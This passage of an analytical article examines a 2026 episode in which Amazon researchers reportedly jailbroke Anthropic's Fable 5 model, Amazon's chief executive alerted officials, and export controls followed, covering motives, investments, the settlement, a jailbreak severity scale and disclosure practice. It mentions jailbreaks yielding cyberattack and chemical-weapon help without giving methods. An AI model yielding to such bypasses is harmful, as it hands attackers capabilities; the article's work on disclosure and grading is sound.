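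These statements do not show whether Amazon warned Anthropic before it told the government. On 12 June Anthropic referred to potential jailbreaks "that have been disclosed to us", so someone had told it about at least one by that evening, but it did not say who or when. On 30 June it still did not say when Amazon had first contacted it. Anthropic would have had fair grounds to complain if Amazon had gone to officials first, and it made no public complaint. But it depends on Amazon for money and computing capacity, so it had reason to be tactful either way.

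Herrera and Nolan also report public remarks by two Anthropic executives in the week after the order. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" on AI regulation. Chris Cauri, managing director of Anthropic's international business, told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would be back within days. Neither remark concerned Amazon, and no later comment by Amodei about Amazon's role is known.

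### What officials have said under their own names

David Sacks came closest to identifying Amazon, though he did not name it. In his 13 June post on X, in which he said Amodei had refused to act, he attributed the discovery to a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, according to Nolan's paraphrase. The description fits Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, belonged to Project Glasswing and sold cloud services to federal agencies. It fits Microsoft or Google almost as well, and the identification is secure only because of the press reports and Anthropic's later post.

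Sacks was also vouching for the source. Anthropic was arguing that the finding was trivial, and readers would take it more seriously if it came from a company Anthropic trusted. Sacks referred to one partner and one jailbreak, which matches Anthropic's understanding that officials had received a single finding. This makes it a little less likely that the other companies that phoned officials had found their own jailbreaks.

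Sacks was only an adviser by then, and he was passing on what others had told him. The White House did not respond to several requests for comment from Herrera and Nolan. Officials had talked at length to Axios, Politico and Fox Business on condition of anonymity, so they could make Amazon's warning sound decisive without having to defend that description in public.

Lutnick's letter apparently does not mention a jailbreak, so it does not confirm a link between a jailbreak and the restrictions. GeekWire wrote that the directive "cited a method for jailbreaking" Fable 5, which would be official confirmation, but that detail comes from Anthropic's account of what it believed the government's reason was.

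Bessent, who could most easily confirm the call, has apparently said nothing about it publicly. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, published while Anthropic was still negotiating, helps explain why officials might have sent Jassy to him. In April, Bessent met Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks from Anthropic's Mythos. He then helped shape the 2 June executive order, which put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. Anthropic calls it a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

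Nine days before Jassy's reported call, Bessent's department had taken on formal responsibility for the sort of information Jassy had. This makes the referral in Fortune's account more believable, although only people familiar with Amazon have described it. It also means that Bessent was already worried that Mythos models could be dangerous and did not need Jassy to persuade him.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, is the only official known to have been asked publicly about Jassy. At the House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny the report that Jassy had raised concerns.

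### Where the three sides agree

| Point | Amazon | Anthropic | Officials and advisers, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | Not addressed | Yes | Yes (Sacks) |
| Amazon's researchers did it | Not addressed | Yes, since 30 June | A "partner" of both sides (Sacks) |
| The government knew before it issued the order | Not addressed | Yes | Yes (Sacks) |
| Jassy spoke to Bessent | Will not discuss | Not addressed | Neither confirmed nor denied (Kessler) |
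| The finding led to the order | Not addressed | Believed so on 12 June; later said only that the order "came after" | Yes, once Amodei refused to act (Sacks); officials relied on their own evaluation (Kessler) |

Read literally, Amazon's statement to reporters described only its general practice, so there is no fact about the events of 11 and 12 June that all three sides have confirmed. They do agree that Amazon's views on security are worth taking seriously. Amazon said that governments ask for its advice, Sacks called the source a trusted partner, and Anthropic chose Amazon to help write the rules for judging jailbreaks.

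Amazon also does not appear to have objected when Anthropic named Amazon's researchers. Amy Herzog, the AWS security chief, has since written that her company's AI Red Team worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's protections. There is therefore no serious dispute that the finding came from Amazon, although the company has not publicly claimed it. Reports of Jassy's own role still rely on unnamed sources.

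## Explanations offered for Jassy's warning

Jassy has not explained why he raised the jailbreak with officials, and no direct evidence of his motive appears to be public. The closest is the unsourced report that he told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, which may not have been his real reason. Axios asked that first weekend why Amazon would do this to a company it had invested in so heavily. Most answers since then have been inferred from Amazon's business interests. Several could be true together, since Jassy could have been alarmed by the flaw and also untroubled that it embarrassed a competitor.

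### Alarm about security

Roytburg describes a "benefit-of-the-doubt view", without naming anyone who holds it, in which people at Amazon were unnerved by what they saw in Fable 5 and wanted the government to know. The finding was real, and Anthropic had been telling partners such as AWS since April how dangerous a Mythos model could be. Amazon also had an unusually direct reason to care, because if Fable 5 helped attackers, some of the software they attacked would be running on Amazon's servers. As a large shareholder in Anthropic, Amazon would also suffer if a serious attack were traced to the model.

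Jassy's warning is hard to explain mainly because the finding looks minor in hindsight. Even Anthropic's smallest model could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Jassy may not have known that on 11 June. He presumably relied on a summary from researchers who had had access to the model for two days at most. But those researchers had also tested a version of Opus, so they had some basis for telling him whether Fable 5 was worse than what Amazon already sold, though nobody has reported whether they did.

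The shutdown affected AWS, so Amazon also seems to have kept offering Fable 5 to its own customers until then. If Amazon had believed the model was dangerous, it might have suspended sales while it waited for a fix. Its contract may not have allowed that, and it had only a day or two to decide. Still, the continued sales suggest concern more than a belief that disaster was close.

### Routine contact with the government

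Jassy may simply have been answering a request from officials. Amazon said governments often seek its advice on security risks, and Politico's source said officials had asked for feedback on Fable 5.

David Sacks's wording slightly suggests that nobody requested the warning. In a post that the Miami Herald quotes, he wrote that a trusted partner "who was testing Fable came forward with a jailbreak", and "came forward" usually describes someone who volunteers information. But Sacks may have known this only secondhand, so the phrase is weak evidence.

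The calls from at least five other, unnamed companies fit this explanation quite well, since Amazon's own investments and grievances can't explain why those companies called. If they included banks or security firms, contacting officials about Fable 5 was probably just what worried companies did that week, but if they were mostly Anthropic's competitors, the calls would suggest a less innocent motive.

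It was less routine for Amazon's chief executive to take the matter to a cabinet member. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the flaw, but Jassy spoke to Bessent before Anthropic had much chance to patch it. His choice of Bessent is easier to explain, because Fortune reported that White House officials sent him to Bessent.

Amazon's government business also gave Jassy a reason to want officials to think well of him. That could plausibly have motivated the call, but no named commentator appears to have argued that it did.

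### A remark whose effect he did not foresee

Herrera and Nolan come closest to this explanation when they write that the crackdown began "almost by accident", although they leave open whether Jassy expected export controls. The controls would have been hard to predict because, as Nolan points out, the government had never before used them to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Jassy might reasonably have expected officials to call Anthropic, ask some pointed questions and wait for a fix.

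However, even if Jassy didn't foresee the exact measure, he could have guessed after the Pentagon dispute that the administration might react harshly to a report of a security flaw in Anthropic's newest model.

Lack of foresight also explains only the outcome, not Jassy's reason for mentioning the jailbreak, which may have been alarm, habit or a less friendly motive. But his expectations matter a great deal to the commercial explanations, which require that he wanted Anthropic to be harmed or at least accepted the risk. Whether harm to Anthropic would have been in Amazon's interest depends on how much money Amazon had invested in it.

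### How much Amazon had invested

News reports in June gave figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic that seem to conflict. Roytburg wrote that Amazon had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more. Herrera and Nolan, and the Miami Herald, put the investment at about $13 billion. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* said Amazon had invested another $25 billion in April.

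The $25 billion was mostly a promise. In April Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more in the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) sets out what Amazon had actually paid by the end of June, using Amazon's second-quarter report:

| Period | Investment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion | $8 billion |
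| April 2026 | Nonvoting preferred stock (Series G) | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Nonvoting preferred stock (Series H) | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Not yet paid | Remainder of the April promise | Up to $15 billion | Up to $33 billion |

The $8 billion and $13 billion figures are therefore both correct, but for different dates. On 28 May, Anthropic had announced its Series H funding round, which included $5 billion from Amazon. By the time of the call, Amazon had paid or agreed to pay $18 billion in total.

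According to Amazon's first-quarter report, Anthropic can draw the last $15 billion only as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and must give Amazon notes or stock in return. The arrangement expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares.

Those investments were worth far more than Amazon had paid for them. At the end of March, Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $32.0 billion and its notes at $42.2 billion, a total of $74.2 billion. Then investors in the Series H round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Companies revalue this kind of preferred stock when similar shares sell at a new price, so Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion for the second quarter, according to its filing, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The investing site INDmoney reports that by 30 June the preferred stock stood at $92.5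 billion and the notes at $97.9 billion.

The preferred stock rose from $32.0 billion in March to $92.5 billion through $10 billion of new investment and the $50.5 billion gain. With the notes, the total was $190.4 billion. A week before Jassy's call, Fortune (2026) gave outside estimates that started at roughly $135 billion. Those estimates were derived from Amazon's filings because the company did not disclose its percentage stake.

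Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax "other income" for the quarter, primarily from Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income from its entire business. The gain from Anthropic was unrealized, and almost all of it came from a price set before Jassy's call, so he could have known roughly how much Amazon stood to lose.

### What a setback would cost

At the end-of-June valuation, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $19 billion, more than all the cash it had put into the company and more than the $16.6 billion of operating income that AWS earned in the second quarter. At the low outside estimate of $135 billion for Amazon's stake, the same fall would cost $13.5 billion.

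Tax would reduce the loss. Amazon recorded $15.9 billion of tax expense in the first half, mainly because of its Anthropic gains, according to *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* (Thrift, 2026). That is roughly a quarter of the gains, so a 10% fall might cost about $14 billion after tax. Thrift also notes that such gains can reverse. In 2022, a large loss on shares in the electric-vehicle maker Rivian helped push Amazon into a net loss for the year, although its operations made a profit.

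Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus on 1 June, ten days before the call. A government ban on its newest product could have delayed the listing or lowered the price of its shares.

Jassy may not have thought about the stake in these terms. Amazon can't spend a paper gain, and Thrift advises investors to keep the Anthropic gain separate from the performance of Amazon's business. A chief executive who cares mostly about winning cloud customers might accept a paper loss for a stronger market position, but he would need to expect quite a large benefit.

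The shutdown did no lasting damage to Amazon's investment, though this doesn't show what Jassy expected in June. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares amount to 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon's unconverted notes would add roughly $128 billion if it could turn them all into stock, but they can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit Amazon chose not to waive for the listing.

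### Rivalry with Anthropic

Two analysts Roytburg interviewed gave the most direct commercial explanations. David Linthicum, who has covered cloud computing for many years, noted that Amazon sells competing models through Bedrock and said it "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the research firm Futurum Group argued that Amazon is behind in building the best models, so a setback for the leading developer does not hurt it much.

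Anthropic describes Amazon, which has its own Nova models, partly as a competitor. In its prospectus, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to predict or reduce. It warned that these companies could use what they learn about its operations to improve their own products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. She was speaking generally, not about Jassy's call.

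Amazon could benefit in other ways if customers left Anthropic. OpenAI has agreed to spend more with AWS than Anthropic has. Amazon's first-quarter report lists an existing OpenAI commitment of $38 billion and a further $100 billion over eight years. Amazon would also profit if OpenAI became more valuable, since Amazon had bought or agreed to buy up to $50 billion of OpenAI's stock, all at the same price.

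Deliberate sabotage looks like a bad financial bet for Amazon, though. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $19 billion, and OpenAI's stock would have to rise by 38% to make up the loss, even counting the full $50 billion. Taking Anthropic's sales would not make up the loss either. In May Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over the 18 days of the restrictions. Even if Amazon had captured all of that, including sales of the older Claude models that never went offline, a fall of just over 1% in Anthropic's value would have wiped out the gain. A longer ban would have brought Amazon more customers but also done more damage to its investment.

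Amazon also earns money when Anthropic sells more. Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Over 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS by April. Amazon's cloud business and shareholders therefore lose when Anthropic does badly, though Hinchcliffe may be right that its model-builders do not.

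Roytburg slightly overstates this dependence when she writes that more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. Amazon's first-quarter gains from Anthropic were $16.8 billion before tax, about 42% of its pre-tax income of $39.8 billion. The share exceeds half only if one compares the pre-tax gain with after-tax profit. Even a 42% share gives Amazon a strong financial reason not to hurt Anthropic.

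Gizmodo suggests a narrower explanation, that Amazon and Anthropic are rivals in software security. Anthropic has marketed its latest models on their ability to find software flaws, and Amazon has been developing AI agents that find and repair them. But AWS Continuum, the product Jassy promoted in July, relies on frontier models, so Amazon would not obviously gain from a precedent that let officials switch those models off. Gizmodo also doubts that Amazon expected to win this market by blocking Anthropic for a while.

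### Anthropic's deals with Google and SpaceX

Gizmodo prefers a different commercial explanation, that Amazon resented Anthropic's deals with other suppliers of computing power. Less than a month after Amazon's April investment, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and to rent a SpaceX data centre. Google and Amazon both make chips that they are trying to persuade AI companies to use instead of Nvidia's. Gizmodo also cites a report in The Information that Anthropic habitually signs up partners and then goes to their competitors. In this account, Jassy was firing "a warning shot" to remind Anthropic of Amazon's financial backing.

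Company filings partly support the grievance. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum commitment to Google is $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year. This is well below the $200 billion in the press reports, which may have included spending that Anthropic had not firmly promised. SpaceX's prospectus, which AllMind cites, gives $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year, but the contract or its price might not last, because the contract allows termination on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Amazon, which had backed Anthropic since 2023, was getting a smaller guaranteed annual payment than Google or SpaceX.

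But Amazon knew about much of this when it invested. Anthropic had announced a deal for up to a million Google chips in October 2025, and another large one on 6 April 2026, two weeks before Amazon's announcement. The Google and SpaceX deals that Gizmodo mentions came later, by mid-May. Amazon then chose to use an option to invest another $5 billion in the Series H round, announced on 28 May. An annoyed partner might still buy shares that it expects to rise, but the investment gives little support to the idea of a serious falling-out two weeks before the call.

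Anthropic also needed more computing power than one supplier was likely to provide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion, of which Amazon's $110 billion is about a seventh. Amazon had formed a close partnership with OpenAI a few months earlier, so neither company treated the relationship as exclusive.

If Amazon did want to pressure Anthropic, it had quieter ways. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon could have negotiated harder over scarce chips or future contract terms without involving the Treasury Secretary or risking the value of its shares. The Miami Herald argues that the episode gives cloud companies a new form of leverage over AI developers. It may have that effect, but this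 doesn't show that Jassy wanted the leverage.

Gizmodo infers Amazon's displeasure from the Google and SpaceX deals themselves, with phrases such as "surely did not thrill Amazon", and cites nobody at Amazon who complained about them. This explanation is better supported by numbers than the other commercial ones, but it lacks evidence connecting the grievance to the call.

### Evidence that could settle the question

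The most useful missing fact is when Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak and in how much detail, which both companies' emails should show. If Amazon sent the full report on 9 or 10 June, before Jassy spoke to anyone in government, that would support the explanations of alarm or ordinary security practice. It would not rule out rivalry, since a competitor could notify Anthropic for the sake of appearances. If Anthropic first heard on the afternoon of 11 June or later, Amazon's conduct would be much harder to describe as routine.

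A dated request from the government, such as an email from the White House, the Treasury or CAISI asking Amazon to test Fable 5, would be even more useful. It would largely explain why Jassy raised the subject and make the commercial theories much less convincing. The agenda for the scheduled call on 11 June could show whether the call was really about something else.

Notes of the conversation with Bessent might show what Jassy wanted. He probably did not expect a ban if he asked officials to help get the flaw fixed, but if he asked them to take the model off the market, it would be very hard to argue that his remark was innocent.

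Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, and its researchers presumably test some of them. If records showed that Amazon reported similar flaws in those models to officials just as quickly, that would suggest its warning about Anthropic followed a general policy. If it found comparable flaws and told only OpenAI, Anthropic would have good reason to ask why its own model was handled differently.

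## How the restrictions were lifted and what followed

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Whatever Jassy wanted from his call, the terms on which officials lifted the restrictions suggest what had worried them.

### The negotiations

Herrera and Nolan reported that senior Anthropic technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June to meet White House officials. Amodei spent that weekend on the phone trying to get the order reversed. David Sacks wrote on X that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

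The first round of talks ended without agreement on Monday, leaving the controls in place, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer can currently build.

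By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger. The framework was closer to Anthropic's position, since the company had argued from the start that some jailbreaks matter much less than others.

Anthropic's negotiators also changed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. Officials had complained in June about how Anthropic communicated, so a new negotiator may have helped as much as any technical change.

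### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. His letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

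The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June, so many of Anthropic's partners, especially those abroad, were still waiting for access.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his statement, in which he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

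Lutnick wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

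Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

1. **Early access.** Government partners will be able to test models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
2. **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
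3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic acknowledged that the list combined new proposals with work it was already doing. It had collaborated with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to offer their models for review. The main change may have been that Lutnick could now answer a broken commitment with another export control, even though Anthropic called the industry standard voluntary. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and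 approve" Fable 5. He used the word "approve" even though his department has no general power to license AI models.

None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to check its users' nationality, although the order formally concerned foreigners. Lutnick may have reasoned that foreign access stopped being a problem once the safeguards improved. But the outcome also fits the view that officials wanted the model offline and used export controls because they were available.

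The settlement addressed each of the main reported causes of the order. Anthropic built a new classifier to block Amazon's technique and promised faster warnings to officials, who thought it had dismissed their concerns. The annex let Lutnick decide who could use Mythos 5, which had been the issue in the dispute over SK Telecom. Officials may simply have asked for everything they could get, but if Amazon's jailbreak had been their only concern, blocking it should have been enough.

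Political pressure may also have contributed to the reversal. Several outlets attribute the decision to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would catch up, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this is analysis and not an official explanation.

Amazon reportedly stepped back from the negotiations, though it helped review the report and joined Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners in drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks.

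### The severity framework

Anthropic published an early draft of the scale after Fable 5 returned. It rates Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) on five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that pose no real risk to CJS-4 for critical ones. The three levels in between are low, medium and high. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

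- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches the work of experts or significantly speeds them up.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
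- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, because the flaw has no quick fix or because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

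The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. It is an illustration only, not an official rating.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's facts | On the administration's view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | High, because the bypass reached "portions" of a model with unmatched hacking ability |
| Breadth | Not scored | Medium or high, because the technique worked on several programs and might work on many more |
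| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Low or medium, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while the report was confidential, but higher once the press described the method |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably Medium or High |

Nearly all of the disagreement is in the first row. Anthropic's tests concerned the flaws in Amazon's report, while officials worried about what the same method might extract from Mythos on harder targets. Under the draft, an assessor considers what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, but must still decide whether to judge the examples in hand or test the method further. Two honest assessors using the same scale in June could therefore have given ratings several levels apart.

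The rule that scoring stops when the capability gain is zero also makes Anthropic's main argument against the order part of the standard. Anthropic and Amazon were parties to the dispute, and Microsoft and Google sell AI models whose jailbreaks might one day need a rating. All four would benefit from a scale that tends to produce low scores.

But the rule is not merely self-serving, since a Washington think tank with no product to defend, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has proposed a similar one. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) sets out a four-part test that also treats a jailbreak as less serious if it releases capabilities that are already available. The other three criteria are how many subjects the jailbreak works on, how widely it could spread, and whether it survives a long conversation or works only for a single reply.

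CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run the assessment. They would reproduce each attack, try variants of it, and test it on other developers' models. Trying variants would help answer the officials' question about Fable 5, which Anthropic's published comparison did not answer. But Anthropic might not have accepted the NSA as a neutral judge in June, given that the agency reportedly supported export controls.

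### Whom to tell first

Jassy's call also raised the question of what a company should do when it finds a flaw in a partner's model. The security company Snyk explains that in ordinary software security, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, agrees on a timetable and publishes after the repair. Chris Wysopal of Veracode, one of the early signatories in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), cited this practice in June, saying that the company is normally told about the flaw and allowed to patch it. The practice suits online models well because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install an update.

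There is a reasonable case for also telling the government. Officials have their own networks to defend and may know about threats that the developer does not. A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and the first developer has little reason to warn those companies.

Developers do not always respond well, either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Rich Barton-Cooper describes emailing SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, says they listen to him but dispute how severe his findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. A developer may have a legal incentive to ignore a report, since a written record of a known risk could help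 someone sue it later.

Telling the government first has a drawback that telling the developer doesn't, because officials can order a model offline. Once Jassy had spoken to Bessent, neither Amazon nor Anthropic could control the response. A phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member is also a poor way to convey a technical finding, even if a written report follows.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive the report, grade it, and notify the affected developers and the relevant parts of government at the same time. Everyone would then keep the details secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix.

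According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before it told the government. The weakness in its approach was the timing, because Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and no agreed period for a repair has come to light. Whether that was too hasty depends on how severe the flaw was, which Amazon had to judge without an agreed scale. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says, Amazon could have waited weeks without much risk, but if it gave attackers the abilities of Mythos, even two days might have been too long.

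### Reporting channels since June

Researchers who find a similar flaw in Fable 5 now have more options. Anthropic has opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, that accepts hacking-related jailbreaks of the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They attribute the programme's unusual openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the June order.

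Other channels are narrower. Anthropic and OpenAI run paid programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign strict confidentiality agreements. As of August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

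The executive order of 2 June set up the Treasury-led vulnerability clearinghouse, and Anthropic has promised to participate. The clearinghouse's name suggests it mainly handles software flaws, so it may not be the right place to report that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent body for jailbreaks two months after the order.

Anthropic has promised to notify officials about significant jailbreaks, so a partner that tells only Anthropic can now expect it to pass a serious finding on to them. But Anthropic will normally decide which findings are significant, and Amazon's, which Anthropic considered minor, might not have qualified.

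### Developments up to December 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have placed export controls on another AI model between June and early December. Before Fable 5 returned, however, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, without an export control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

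GPT-5.6 is also a rough comparison for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, by then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is more serious than the narrow one Anthropic says Amazon found, yet no export control seems to have followed. This supports the view that a jailbreak alone was not enough to produce the June order. However, officials had been involved in GPT-5.6's release from the start and may have thought it less dangerous than Mythos.

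In its prospectus, which Reuters saw before the public filing, Anthropic described the June restrictions and warned investors that similar actions could happen again. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters' summary presents this as a risk from the government and does not mention Amazon's part in the episode.

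Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. Risk warnings fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks generously because it helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But it does have a specific basis, since Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The Pentagon dispute also continues. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the September ruling against it, and warned that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

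Amazon and Anthropic have appeared cordial in public since June. Anthropic said on 30 June that it would restore Fable 5 on AWS as quickly as possible, and Amazon has since spoken well of Anthropic. An open break would have been expensive for either company because of their financial ties, so their politeness is weak evidence of what executives said to each other privately after the call.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave Amazon little more say over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still choose a majority of the board. Anthropic also created a class of shares, generally without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". That description fits Amazon, whose preferred stock was already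 nonvoting.
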